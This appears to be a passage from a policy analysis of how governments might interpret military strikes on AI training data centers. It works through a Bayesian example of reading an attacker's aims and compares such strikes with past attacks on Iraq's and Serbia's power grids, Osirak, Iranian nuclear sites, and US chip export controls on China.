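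Misinterpreted warning is a mistake about the attacker's aims, and better evidence could in principle correct it. The damage-limitation window can arise without any mistake, because the government has lost something it may need, and evidence about the attacker's aims will not restore what was lost.

How much of this applies to a computing campus depends on what runs there. Iskander Rehman, writing for the Modern War Institute, reports an estimate that American nuclear command consists of more than 250 systems, with varying degrees of automation. The general in charge of American nuclear forces told senators in March 2025 that nuclear command would use AI in a "tailored" way. Rehman considers it unclear how far AI-enabled conventional systems will become entangled with the nuclear ones. Neither he nor Acton identifies a commercial training campus that supports nuclear command, so an attack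 on a commercial training campus would probably not resemble an attack on early-warning satellites. An attack on a campus that analyzes intelligence would be more similar. If the defense ministry's image analysts used the campus to track the attacker's missiles, losing it during a crisis would make those missiles harder to track when the ministry most wanted to track them.

One objection to this argument comes from Mueller, who assumes that states do not start wars by accident and considers the historical evidence for this strong. That is a good reason to doubt accounts in which two countries go to war without anyone choosing it. But Posen and Acton describe leaders who choose war after misreading an attack or losing something they depended on. Mueller's point still allows for such leaders to pause and check before they decide, if they think it is safe to wait.

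### Inferring aims from effects

In the 1960s, the psychologist Edward Jones developed correspondent inference theory, which holds that observers tend to infer a person's aim from the result of their action. In his example, a boy sees his mother close a door. The room becomes quieter, so the boy concludes that she wanted quiet. The inference is weaker if the observer thinks the act was unintentional or forced by circumstances.

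Abrahms (2006) applied the theory to terrorism. He studied the 28 groups on the US State Department's list of foreign terrorist organizations since 2001. Together, the groups had 42 policy goals, and he counted a goal as a success if the group had at least partly achieved it. By that measure, they succeeded in three of the 42, or 7 percent. Counting more limited gains would have raised the figure to 17 percent. For comparison, Abrahms cites a leading study in which economic sanctions worked 34 percent of the time.

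The kind of target mattered most. All three successes went to groups that mostly attacked military and diplomatic targets. Groups that mostly attacked civilians never achieved their goals, even when those goals were modest. Abrahms argues that victims infer from the civilian deaths, fear and economic damage that the attackers want to destroy their society. They see no point in concessions because they don't believe any would satisfy such an enemy.

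Russia was one of his three case studies. During the war in Chechnya from 1994 to 1996, most Russians thought the Chechens wanted independence, and about 70 percent opposed the war. In September 1999, bombs in apartment buildings killed 229 civilians. Many Russians blamed Chechens and concluded that the Chechens wanted to destroy Russia. Support for letting Chechnya go fell away.

An attacker may strike AI computing to prevent a future model, but the loss of that model is nearly invisible, while everyone notices when a bank's customer service stops working. A government that infers the aim from the visible results will conclude that the attacker was targeting the bank. Covert sabotage might avoid this misreading for as long as the engineers blame a bug.

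Abrahms's result should be treated with caution for several reasons, the first of which is the bombing of Madrid commuter trains in March 2004. *Does Terrorism Ever Work?* (Rose and Murphy 2007) points to this attack, which killed 191 people. The bombers wanted Spain to withdraw its troops from Iraq, and many Spaniards seem to have understood that. In one poll, 49 percent thought a withdrawal would make further attacks less likely. Voters elected a party that had promised to bring the troops home, and it did. Abrahms replied that the election had been close before the bombing and that voters were mainly punishing the government for blaming Basque separatists. But he considered the evidence about public perception a stronger objection, and accepted that Madrid helps to show when attacks on civilians might work. Most Spaniards had opposed the war in Iraq, so they could readily explain the bombing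 as an attempt to achieve a limited aim. People who had never heard of a dispute over frontier training would have no similar explanation for strikes on AI computing.

The statistics also have weaknesses. They include only three successes, and a list of groups still active after 2001 leaves out any that had won and disbanded earlier. Groups that target civilians may fail because they are weak. The data also record whether governments made concessions, not what they believed, so the argument about inference has to rest mostly on the case studies. In an exchange on the scholarly forum H-Diplo/ISSF, Abrahms describes a rival view from bargaining theory, in which violence makes concessions more likely because it proves that the attacker is committed and can cause pain.

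Applying the result to states adds further uncertainty. Abrahms notes that researchers have confirmed this kind of theory in dozens of laboratory experiments but have seldom applied it to international relations. A state has ambassadors, known interests and a long record for intelligence agencies to study, so its victim can judge its aims from far more than the results of one attack. A strike on servers might also kill nobody, whereas the reactions Abrahms describes were mostly responses to deaths. But a state can do much more harm than a terrorist group, so its victim has more reason to assume the worst. Abrahms's work is best used as a warning about which way governments are likely to err, not as an estimate of how often they would misread a strike.

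### Restraint that costs something

An attacker could say that its aim was narrow, but an attacker with broad aims would say the same thing. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, describes two ways to make such messages more believable. A leader can sink costs by paying for something expensive, such as a mobilization, or tie hands by making a commitment that the leader's own public would punish them for breaking. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, traces the idea of tying hands to Schelling. Slantchev argues that military actions both sink costs and tie hands. Quek, in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, identifies two further kinds of cost. In his experiments, all four kinds could improve credibility when the costs were high, but only one could when they were low.

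Most of this research is about threats, where a state wants others to believe that it will fight. An attacker that claims a narrow aim has to persuade its victim that it will stop. The same logic applies, because the useful signals are those that an attacker with broad aims would be unwilling to send. An attacker that never wanted to hit the banks' data centers loses nothing by leaving them alone, but one that wanted to cripple the economy would be giving up a good target.

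Sparing a site suggests limited aims only if the target's officials believe the attacker could have hit it. Otherwise they may think the attacker missed or lacked the weapons. They might also suspect that the attacker left the site running because it had spies inside. If the attacker could return the next week, even one with broad aims would lose little by waiting, so sparing a site is most persuasive when the chance to hit it has clearly passed.

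### A worked example

Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, how much a new piece of evidence should change a government's mind depends on how much better the evidence fits one explanation than the other.

Mueller notes that in a war over Taiwan, either the United States or China might attack the other's AI sector to coerce that country or weaken it militarily or economically. A training campus would be a sensible target even for an attacker with no interest in AGI, so a government can infer little about the attacker's aim from damage to the campus.

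Suppose the target's officials begin with a 30 percent probability that the attacker has the limited aim and 70 percent that it has the broad one. They think an attacker with the limited aim would damage a training campus with probability 0.9, and one with the broad aim with probability 0.6. These numbers are invented to show the method. After the campus is hit, the probability of the limited aim is:

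(0.30 × 0.9) ÷ (0.30 × 0.9 + 0.70 × 0.6) = 0.27 ÷ 0.69 ≈ 39 percent

So a direct hit on the facility that a narrow attacker would choose makes the limited reading only nine points more likely. What happened nearby can matter more. The table combines the damage at the campus with one of two further observations.

| What officials see | Probability under the limited aim | Probability under the broad aim | Resulting belief in the limited aim |
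|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to the training campus | 0.9 | 0.6 | 39% |
| The same damage, plus a regional blackout | 0.3 | 0.6 | 24% |
| The same damage, with nearby inference sites visibly spared | 0.9 | 0.3 | 66% |

The probabilities in the last two rows are for the added observation. The blackout leaves the government less confident than it was at the start that the attacker's aims were narrow, even though the attacker hit the right campus. Visible sparing changes the government's estimate more than anything else in the example, because the officials think an attacker with broad aims would rarely leave those sites alone.

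The calculation assumes that the observations are independent once the aim is fixed, so if officials knew the attacker's aim, news of the damage to the campus would not change how likely they thought a blackout was. This assumption often fails for real power grids. If the campus and the region share a substation, an attack on the campus's electricity might black out the region whichever aim the attacker had. Officials who knew this would keep their belief in the limited aim at 39 percent after the blackout, while officials who didn't would mistakenly lower it to 24 percent.

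Counting each site as separate evidence can also make the attacker's aim look more limited than the evidence supports. Suppose two inference sites survive, and an adviser treats each as a separate sign of restraint. The adviser's estimate of the probability that the aim was limited would then rise to 85 percent. But if both sites survived because of a single decision, or because the attacker had run out of missiles, the second site adds little or no evidence of restraint.

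A government's conclusion depends as much on its starting beliefs as on anything the attacker does during the strike. If the campus is damaged and the inference sites are spared, a government that first gave the limited aim a 10 percent chance would raise that to only 33 percent, while one that started at 60 percent would reach 87 percent. During a war over Taiwan, the target might think an attacker with broad aims was just as likely to hit the campus as one with the limited aim, in which case the damage to the campus would not change its beliefs.

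### Why belief does not settle the response

A government can think that the broad reading is probably wrong and still act on it. People insure their houses without expecting a fire, because an uninsured fire would cost far more than the premium.

Suppose a government is deciding whether to prepare for a wider attack, for instance by putting its forces on alert. Suppose also that over-reacting to a limited aim does 1 unit of harm, and failing to prepare for a broad aim does 9. If *p* is the probability that the aim was broad, the expected harm is 9*p* from doing nothing and 1 − *p* from preparing. Preparing does less expected harm when 9*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, that is, when *p* is above 10 percent.

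Even in the most reassuring row of the table, the broad aim has a 34 percent probability, more than three times the threshold. To avoid these preparations, the attacker would have to raise the government's belief in the limited aim above 90 percent, which would require all the evidence together to be 21 times as likely under the limited aim as under the broad one. In the example, the damage to the campus and the spared sites together are only 4.5 times as likely.

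Restraint can still matter, because each possible response has its own threshold. If under-reacting does *k* times as much harm as over-reacting, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + *k*). An alert is fairly easy to call off, so *k* is large and the threshold low. But if the aim was limited, bombing the attacker's power stations could start the war that the government hoped to avoid, so over-reacting might do twice as much harm as under-reacting. Then *k* is 0.5 and the threshold about 67 percent. After damage to the campus alone, the probability of the broad aim is 61 percent, so the government holds back. With the blackout as well, the probability is 76 percent, so the government retaliates.

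So the attacker's choice of targets might greatly affect whether the other side hits back, while having little effect on whether it goes on alert. The alert would bring its own risks by recreating the security dilemma, since the attacker would see forces moving and have to decide whether they were defensive.

Real cabinets do not calculate like this, and their members rarely agree on how harmful under-reacting or over-reacting would be. A defense minister may consider under-reacting twenty times as harmful as over-reacting, while the finance minister considers it only twice as harmful. The arithmetic is still useful to an assessor, because two people who seem to disagree about the attacker's motives may disagree only about how bad each mistake would be.

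### Three grounds for alarm

A government may react strongly to a strike on AI computing because it is unsure of the attacker's intent, fears being wrong, or has actually lost power. Outside observers may find it hard to tell these reasons apart.

Narrower targeting reduces doubt about intent more easily than other doubts. An attacker that avoids causing a blackout and visibly leaves inference sites running gives officials evidence for the limited reading, provided they can see that it had a choice. In the example, the probability of the limited reading is 24 percent after a blackout and 66 percent when the attacker visibly spares inference sites. The improvement will be much smaller if the government was deeply suspicious from the start or learns about the spared sites only after deciding what to do.

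A government can still fear being wrong after most of its doubt has gone, because that fear also depends on how bad the worse mistake would be. Narrower targeting can help here too. If the attack spares the government's warning systems, communications and intelligence analysis, the government can wait, watch for a second attack and respond in time. Suppose this reduces the harm from under-reacting from nine times that of over-reacting to twice. The threshold for preparing rises from 10 to 33 percent, even though the government's view of the attacker hasn't changed. The government in the most favorable row of the table, at 34 percent, is then on the borderline. The most useful restraint may therefore be to spare a military system the attacker would have liked to destroy, rather than the civilian services it would mention in its public statement.

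Neither kind of restraint does much to reduce the country's loss of power, because the strike is meant to delay its next model. A more effective strike causes a larger loss. Schelling's *Arms and Influence* distinguishes responding to an escalation to avoid losing ground from responding to punish a breach of the rules. A government that fully accepts that the strike was meant only to slow AI training still has both reasons to respond.

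How much the target government minds a delayed model depends on how valuable it thinks advanced AI is. In a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that AGI would give its owner only limited leverage over a country with a secure nuclear arsenal, because neither new weapons nor a richer economy would make such a country safe to invade. A target that agreed with him could accept the delay more calmly, but the same belief would have given an attacker much less reason to strike. Mueller expects leaders' beliefs about AGI to matter more than the technology's real effects, and the target would learn from an attack how much at least one other government valued frontier training.

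## Comparing with past attacks on power grids and nuclear sites

No government has yet had to interpret a strike on its AI training, but several have had to interpret the bombing of their power stations or nuclear plants. Electricity resembles compute in that many different users share one supply, including hospitals, factories and air defenses. An attack on a nuclear plant is a closer model for a limited strike, because the plant often has one main purpose and the attacker can more easily say what the attack was for.

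All of these cases have many public statements but little evidence of what the target's leaders privately believed. An assessor has to infer those beliefs largely from the leaders' actions, which usually had several causes.

### Iraq, 1991

In January 1991, a US-led coalition began a 43-day air campaign to force Iraq out of Kuwait. "We do not seek the destruction of Iraq," President George H. W. Bush said in the second week. Human Rights Watch's *The Air War Against Iraq* compares such statements with the target lists officials read to reporters. The early lists included airfields, missile launchers and weapons plants but not the electricity supply, even though bombs and missiles disabled 13 of Iraq's 20 generating plants within days.

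The planners' military reason for attacking electricity was to force Iraq's leadership, telephone network, air defenses and chemical and biological weapons plants onto backup power. Some also hoped that blacking out Baghdad would weaken Saddam Hussein's control of the country. Bush wanted to avoid lasting damage to the economy, so the planners decided that crews should hit switching equipment and spare the generator halls. American analysts expected switching equipment to take about a year to repair and a generator hall about five, according to *Allied Air War Struck Broadly in Iraq* (Gellman, 1991).

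That limit largely failed. The written guidance did not reach every unit until early February, after most of the damage had been done. American targeting officers had also learned to prefer large aiming points such as generator halls to small ones such as transformers, and the attacks hit boilers and generator halls about as often as switching equipment. Iraqi officials inspecting the wrecked turbines could not have known that planners in Riyadh had asked for them to be spared.

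The coalition put about 88 percent of Iraq's generating capacity out of use, and the rest was in small plants that could supply only their own areas. A 1994 thesis on attacking electrical systems, by the American airman Thomas Griffith, gives a steeper fall, from 9,500 megawatts to less than 300. Iraqi engineers caused some of the loss. The manager at Nasiriyah disconnected his station on January 19, 1991, although it could still generate, and others shut plants down to protect equipment or hoping to avoid more bombing. Cloud companies might also shut down undamaged data centers as a precaution after a strike on one campus, and ministers would then blame the attacker for those shutdowns too.

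The Los Angeles Times' *Gossamer Helps Black Out Baghdad* (1991) quotes the manager of Baghdad's Doura power station: "When you cut electricity, you cut water." Water purification and sewage treatment broke down, and cholera and typhoid spread. A Harvard medical team projected that at least 170,000 children under five would die in the following year from the delayed effects of the bombing. William Arkin of Greenpeace put the additional civilian deaths between April and December 1991 at 70,000 to 90,000, while Greenpeace estimated that the bombs had directly killed about 2,300 civilians. The larger figures are uncertain, and they cover months in which sanctions, two crushed rebellions and the government's own priorities also caused deaths. But senior officers told Gellman that the worst civilian suffering came from weapons that hit their intended targets.

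The military results are harder to find. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm*, a review by the auditors of the US Congress, counts the electrical targets among the campaign's clear successes, but that judgment is about damage, not military effects. Griffith saw some of the effects himself while Iraq held him prisoner in Baghdad for six weeks. Most of the places where his captors took him had no electricity, but two intelligence headquarters did, and at one of them he rode an elevator down to his cell. He concluded that attacks on national power systems usually fail to achieve strategic aims in limited wars, even when they cut the power. The political scientist Robert Pape told Gellman that the civilian sector suffers first because states sacrifice it first. A government short of compute would probably also put its defense ministry ahead of its banks, so even a strike meant to weaken the army could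 mainly hurt civilians.

After the war, planners described wider aims than the briefers had. Colonel John Warden, a senior Air Force strategist, told Gellman that Saddam could not restore the electricity without foreign help, and that this gave the coalition "long-term leverage". Another planner said the message to Iraqis was that the coalition would fix their electricity once they removed Saddam. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney called every target legitimate and said he would do the same again. The planners' defenders say the planners had expected Saddam to fall and the coalition to help with repairs. They also point out that Iraq rebuilt faster than predicted, with Baghdad's main plant reportedly back at 90 percent of capacity by mid-1992. Kenneth Roth of Human Rights Watch, quoted in Global Policy Forum's *Avoid Harm To Iraqi Civilians, Says Rights Group*, later called the bombing of the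 electrical system an example of what must not happen again.

Before the planners had explained their aims, one reporter in Baghdad concluded from the first two days of bombing that a major objective was to shatter normal life, and another thought early on that the aim was to destroy the country economically. Both inferred the aim from the effects, which the psychologists' theory treats as a common source of error, but the planners' later accounts partly support their conclusions. In other cases the effects gave little clue to the aim. In February, aircraft brought down two bridges in central Baghdad because planners believed that communications cables ran underneath, but residents saw only the loss of the bridges.

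None of these reporters knew what Saddam thought, and Iraq's actions don't show it either. Iraq began firing missiles at Israel on January 18, and in mid-February its ruling council said it was ready to deal with the UN demand to leave Kuwait. But Iraq was already at war with a coalition that had come to expel its army, so neither the missiles nor the offer can be traced to the loss of electricity.

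### Serbia, 1999

NATO bombed Yugoslavia, then made up of Serbia and Montenegro, for 78 days in 1999 to make President Slobodan Milošević withdraw his forces from Kosovo. At the start of May, its aircraft scattered graphite filaments over parts of Serbia's power grid, which short-circuited the equipment without destroying it. About 70 percent of Serbia lost electricity, and engineers restored most of it within a day or so. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, credits these munitions with greatly reducing permanent damage.

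NATO's attack on Yugoslavia's power grid had as good a claim as any attack on a shared civilian and military supply to be seen as limited. NATO said it wanted to disrupt the Yugoslav military's command and control, and it chose a means that let the civilian supply recover. But its spokesman, Jamie Shea, also told reporters that NATO had its finger on Yugoslavia's light switch and could turn off the power whenever it wanted. Belgrade called the blackout an attack on civilians, and Shea's remark made that charge easier to believe because civilians used the same power supply as the army.

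Later in May, NATO bombed power stations and transformer yards with explosives, causing lasting damage. Many homes lost running water as well as electricity. By then, the official explanation had shifted from disrupting the army to putting pressure on the country. Shea now said that if Milošević wanted his people to have water and electricity, he had only to accept NATO's conditions. The air commander, Lieutenant General Michael Short, had also said publicly that he hoped Serbs without power or bridges would start asking what Milošević was doing.

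Iraq had been through the same sequence much faster. Iraqi power officials told the Los Angeles Times that a shiny material fell on the lines on the first night and shut down nearly the whole system. Missiles wrecked the Doura station two days later. So a government whose data center is shut down by a temporary fault that breaks nothing has two precedents for expecting heavier attacks. The attacker may regard reversible damage as proof of restraint, while the target may see it as a demonstration or a first step.

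Milošević accepted NATO's terms in early June. Stephen Hosmer of RAND concluded that he gave in mainly because he expected far more destructive bombing if he refused. Hosmer relied partly on statements by Milošević and his associates. These are better evidence of private belief than anything available for Iraq, although leaders explaining a defeat have reasons to exaggerate the force they faced. Milošević also gave in because Russia had withdrawn its diplomatic support and NATO was openly discussing a ground invasion.

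If Hosmer is right, Milošević expected NATO to destroy his country's infrastructure and made concessions instead of escalating. That differs from the pattern Abrahms found with terrorist groups, perhaps because Milošević had been offered specific terms and believed that accepting them would end the bombing. He also had almost no means of hurting NATO's members at home.

### A growing list of accepted targets

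Each of these campaigns made the next one easier to justify. *The Dangerous Rise of “Dual-Use” Objects in War* (Hathaway, Khan and Revkin, 2025) traces how the United States came to treat more and more of the things civilians depend on as legitimate targets, though the law of war recognises no separate "dual-use" category. It describes a "ratchet effect", in which one war's wider targeting becomes the precedent for the next.

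One classification divides dual-use targets into three groups. Some, such as bridges and airports, by their nature serve both soldiers and civilians. Others, such as an apartment building where fighters store weapons, become dual-use when an armed group moves in. The most disputed group is "war-sustaining" objects, such as banks and oil wells, which support an enemy's forces with money or supplies.

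American doctrine was moving toward the war-sustaining group before the Gulf War. A 1980 Air Force handbook permitted attacks on economic targets that only indirectly supported enemy operations, and a Navy handbook followed in 1989. The 1991 campaign hit electricity, oil, transport and media infrastructure. In 1999, NATO widened its target list as the war went on, adding factories that it said made chemicals and parts for both military and civilian use. Some allies resisted, and the United States set up its own process for approving targets. American auditors later argued that the allies' restrictions had lengthened the war. From 2014, in the campaign against the Islamic State group, American aircraft bombed banks, cash stores and oil tankers.

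To examine that last campaign, Hathaway and colleagues compiled 9,611 entries from the military's strike announcements between October 2014 and December 2018. They compared these with more than 1,300 assessments of alleged civilian casualties, which one of the researchers had obtained through a lawsuit, and with reporting from the places bombed. They found that strikes on dual-use objects were far more common than the announcements suggested. The announcements listed the military's intended targets, so they can't establish what it actually hit or what the people there lost.

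Other governments have taken up the practice. Hathaway and colleagues cite a count of 223 Russian strikes on Ukraine's power infrastructure over seven months, and a Russian diplomat told a UN committee that "quasi-civil infrastructure" might be a legitimate target. Under the Pentagon's legal manual, power stations generally qualify as military targets in wartime, yet America's top general called Russia's deliberate attacks on the Ukrainian grid a war crime. The International Criminal Court has since issued arrest warrants for two Russian commanders over those attacks. Hathaway and colleagues see this resistance as evidence that most of the world has not accepted the longer list.

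The longer list would give an attacker that wants only to slow AI training more precedents for calling a data center a lawful target. But those precedents come from campaigns to defeat an army or bring down a government, and citing them invites the target to conclude that the attacker has similar aims. *Dual-Use Objects and Dual-Purpose Attacks*, a commentary from the Lieber Institute at West Point, distinguishes an object with two uses from an attack with two purposes. Iraq's grid was a dual-use object, and the planners later said the attack on it had more than one purpose.

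### Osirak, 1981

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. Israel said that Iraq meant to use the reactor to make atomic bombs. This was plausible because Iraq was buying large amounts of uranium and had more than enough oil for its energy needs. Israel also said that a later attack could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Prime Minister Menachem Begin went further and declared that Israel would not let any enemy develop weapons of mass destruction.

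Iraq denied wanting a bomb and took its complaint to the UN Security Council, which unanimously condemned the attack. Iraq did not strike back. It was nine months into a war with Iran, had no border with Israel, and could hardly have fought on a second front, so its restraint may not mean that it saw the raid as limited.

Over the longer term, Iraq responded by rebuilding in secret. It switched from plutonium, which requires a reactor, to enriched uranium, and pursued three methods of enrichment at once. It hid and dispersed the work and built decoys. When the Gulf War began ten years later, the American target list included one large nuclear complex and a uranium mine. By October 1991, UN inspectors had identified 21 facilities, and Iraq had accumulated roughly a third of the highly enriched uranium needed for a weapon.

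Iraq could have understood Israel's aim correctly and still responded this way. A government that knows which capability an attacker wants to remove also knows what to hide. After a strike on a training campus, a state could spread its next training runs over more sites and mix them with ordinary commercial work. A second strike would then be harder to confine to AI training, and the state would have more reason to see it as an attack on national power.

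### Iran, 2025 and 2026

On June 22, 2025, the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Israel had been attacking Iran since June 13 and had gone well beyond nuclear targets, killing senior commanders and striking energy sites and state television. American officials tried to separate the U.S. strike from that campaign. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the mission was not about regime change, and Vice President JD Vance said the United States was at war with Iran's nuclear program, not with Iran. American officials reportedly sent Tehran a similar message in private. But later that day, President Donald Trump asked on social media why there wouldn't be a regime change if the current regime could not make Iran great again.

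Iran's foreign minister condemned the attack and said his country reserved all options. The next day, after giving warning, Iran fired missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar. Iranian officials said they had used as many missiles as the Americans had used bombs. Nobody died, Trump thanked Iran for the notice, and a ceasefire followed within hours. In July, Iran suspended its cooperation with UN nuclear inspectors.

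Few governments have matched their response to a limited strike so closely. Iran chose a military target, signaled a limit to its retaliation and left room to stop. But this doesn't show that its leaders believed Hegseth. They had lost commanders, air defenses and missile launchers over the previous ten days, and Trump had threatened much heavier attacks if they retaliated. Even if they were convinced that America's aims were broad, they might have fired the same few missiles to gain time.

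On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on a far larger scale. The opening strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and Trump called on Iranians to take over their government. This time Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and several Gulf states, and later also targeted commercial data centers.

The second war doesn't prove that the claims made in 2025 were false. Hegseth may have described the aim of that strike accurately, and the aim may have changed over the next eight months. But this makes little difference to the target, because Iranian officials who accepted the limited reading in June 2025 would have badly misjudged the following year, even if they were right about the strike itself. Any government that hears such an assurance in future can cite Iran as a reason to doubt it. The problem would be worse for AI, because a strike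 only delays a training program. Once the target had rebuilt, the attacker would have to strike again or give up, so the target could learn little about the next year even from a sincere promise that the attacker planned only one strike.

Unlike the other cases, the two episodes show how largely the same state responded to attacks on different targets. Iran answered the bombing of three nuclear sites with one announced salvo, and an attack on its leadership with a regional war. This difference is consistent with the choice of targets affecting retaliation. The comparison is imperfect because by 2026 Iran had seen restraint followed by a bigger attack, and its surviving leaders were fighting to keep power.

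### How far the comparison with compute holds

The lesson from past attacks that best applies to AI computing is that an attack on a shared system is hard to keep within its intended limits. In Iraq, the planners' restrictions weakened considerably as they passed from headquarters to the aircrews, and Iraq's own engineers added to the outages. Both could happen in a strike on a computing campus. Attackers also tend to have several aims and to announce the narrowest, so the target can reasonably discount what they announce.

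A strike on an AI campus would probably harm civilians much less than the attacks on Iraq's power grid did. Utilities can't store enough electricity to run a country, and without it water pumps stop. The coalition disabled 88 percent of Iraq's generation, whereas the largest AI campus in the United States holds about 5 percent of the country's AI capacity. Some of a campus's customers could move to other sites. Iraq also had spare capacity, since its highest prewar demand was 5,160 of 9,500 megawatts, but the coalition hit so much of the system that the spare plants couldn't help. Most people could probably live with the disruption from a single strike on compute, so the target state would be more likely than Iraq was to see the attack as limited. A campaign against many campuses would remove that advantage.

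A limited strike on AI computing would be harder to explain than past strikes on nuclear sites. Governments had argued for years about what Iraq and Iran were doing with uranium, so other governments knew what the attacker objected to, even if they rejected its evidence. An enrichment plant also does little for the rest of the economy. Frontier training has no comparable history of inspections and UN resolutions, and the chips it uses often serve paying customers too. The nearest equivalent to Osirak would be a computing campus that was used only to train one model and that the target state had itself described that way.

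All of these attacks also took place in or alongside a war. Iraq in 1991 and Serbia were fighting the states that bombed their grids, Iraq was fighting Iran when Israel bombed Osirak, and the American strike on Iran in June 2025 joined an Israeli campaign already under way. War gives officials a ready explanation for an attack, which they would lack if an AI campus were struck in peacetime. None of these cases shows how a government would interpret such a strike.

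Above all, none of the targets was a nuclear-armed great power. Milošević could not bomb Washington, and Iran's options had shrunk by the time it chose to strike Al Udeid. Their restraint may have reflected weakness more than any belief about the attacker's aims. The United States or China could respond to a strike on its data centers with a similar attack or a much larger one. These precedents are therefore better evidence of how people interpret such attacks than of how a great power would respond, and assessors should not be reassured that most of the targets held back.

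## Comparing with how Beijing read limits on chip exports

China, unlike Iraq, Serbia or Iran, is a nuclear-armed great power, and the United States has openly limited its supply of AI chips since October 2022. China's reaction to those limits is the closest available evidence of how such a state interprets an attempt to restrict its computing power.

Beijing's reaction to the export controls can't show how it would react to force. The controls are peaceful and lawful under American law, and companies can study the published rules and work around them. They hold back chips that have not arrived, and every chip already in a Chinese data center kept running, whereas a strike would remove compute that people were using that day. Beijing would probably be angrier about a strike than about the controls, but it is less clear that it would see a larger aim behind the strike, because a rule covering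 every buyer in China is in one respect much broader than an attack on a single campus.

### What Washington restricted

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that licenses sensitive exports, issued the first rules on October 7, 2022. An AI chip needed a license for China if it had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. BIS calculated the score by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds. It performed 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

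Frontier training needs fast links between chips, so the second measurement helped single out chips suited to training. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which had slower links but full processing power. BIS responded in October 2023 by dropping the link test and relying on processing power, both in total and per unit of chip area. Nvidia's next product for China, the H20, scored just under the new limits. It was weak at training but good at inference, and in April 2025 Washington required a license to export it too.

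| Nvidia chip | Processing score | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | License needed under 2022 rules? | License needed under 2023 rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No, until April 2025 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |

Within three years, limits that began with chips for training had reached a chip sold mainly for inference. This could have happened without anyone planning it, because the supplier twice adapted to the limits and the regulator extended them each time. An attacker that wanted only to slow training would have a similar reason to widen its strikes if the target moved its training into data halls the attacker had spared.

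The 2022 rules also went well beyond AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) lists limits on equipment for Chinese factories that make logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometers or below, or memory chips above certain densities. By default, the bureau would refuse licenses for Chinese-owned factories. Americans needed permission to help with production at these factories, which can also make parts for phones and laptops.

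The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave a military reason for the chip export limits. In its announcement, it called the updates "targeted" and said that China used these chips to build advanced weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. The rule itself cites military-civil fusion, China's policy of using civilian industry and research for defense. But the license requirement for AI chips applied to Chinese hospitals as well as the army. An attacker could use the same argument, that civilian compute may end up serving the military, to justify striking a data center campus shared by civilian and military users.

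Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, gave the best-known defense of the controls in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership* (Sullivan, 2023). He said the United States was protecting basic technologies with "a small yard and high fence", meaning strict limits on very few things. He rejected Beijing's phrase "technology blockade" and said the controls covered a narrow slice of technology that could tilt the military balance. He also noted that trade between the United States and China had set a record the year before.

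The yard was indeed small as a share of trade, but Sullivan had already undercut any suggestion that it was small in importance. Three weeks before the 2022 rules, Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, suggested that 80 percent of America's overall success might depend on 20 percent of technologies. He placed computing in that group and described it as a source of both economic growth and military modernization. He said the United States had previously been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in such fields, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. He also described the export controls against Russia as proof that such measures could impose costs on adversaries and, over time, weaken them in battle.

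A Chinese official had good reason not to reconcile the speeches, though a sympathetic listener could, since Sullivan wanted an American lead in only a few technologies. Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022) reports that at a public briefing on October 13, 2022, BIS itself connected the new rules to his remark about the lead. Covington's *U.S. Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2022), another American law firm's note to clients, described the policy as "technology containment".

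### When Beijing began to speak of containment

Chinese officials were accusing Washington of containing the whole country well before October 2022. In July 2021, Vice Foreign Minister Xie Feng met the American deputy secretary of state, Wendy Sherman. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Xie Feng* (2021), he told her that Chinese people saw American talk of competition and cooperation as a thin cover for containing and suppressing China, and complained that Washington cut off supplies whenever it thought it had the advantage. Pressenza, an international news agency, reported that he also accused the United States of mobilizing its entire government and society to bring China down.

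Scholars said similar things. Xin, writing at Fudan University in Shanghai, argued in *Sherman visit shows US' condescending attitude does not work on China* that the United States was unwilling to accept China's rise. *Views from the People's Republic of China on US-China Relations*, by the American research organization CNA, found that many Chinese specialists expected Biden to pursue containment as Donald Trump had. They reasoned that Washington saw China as a strategic competitor and that toughness was popular with American voters. One specialist, however, expected Biden to be more pragmatic, rational and balanced.

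This language came before the 2022 rules but after some other American limits on Chinese technology. Washington had restricted the telecommunications company Huawei in 2019 and cut off much of its chip supply in 2020. Xie's complaint about supplies probably referred to such measures. So when the 2022 rules came, Beijing had already settled on a description of American aims and had some evidence for it.

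Xi Jinping used the strongest version in March 2023, speaking to business delegates at an annual political meeting. According to the Chinese account from the state broadcaster CCTV, he said Western countries led by the United States had subjected China to all-round 遏制、围堵、打压 (containment, encirclement and suppression). An English summary published alongside the Chinese account on a China Daily website omits that sentence.

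Xi was describing the five years since the Communist Party congress of October 2017, and the chip rules came at the very end of that period, five months before he spoke. The trade war that began in 2018 and the campaign against Huawei fit his description better than the rules do. His report to the next party congress, which opened nine days after BIS issued the rules, had already warned that foreign attempts to suppress and contain China could escalate at any time. Party officials had been drafting that report for months.

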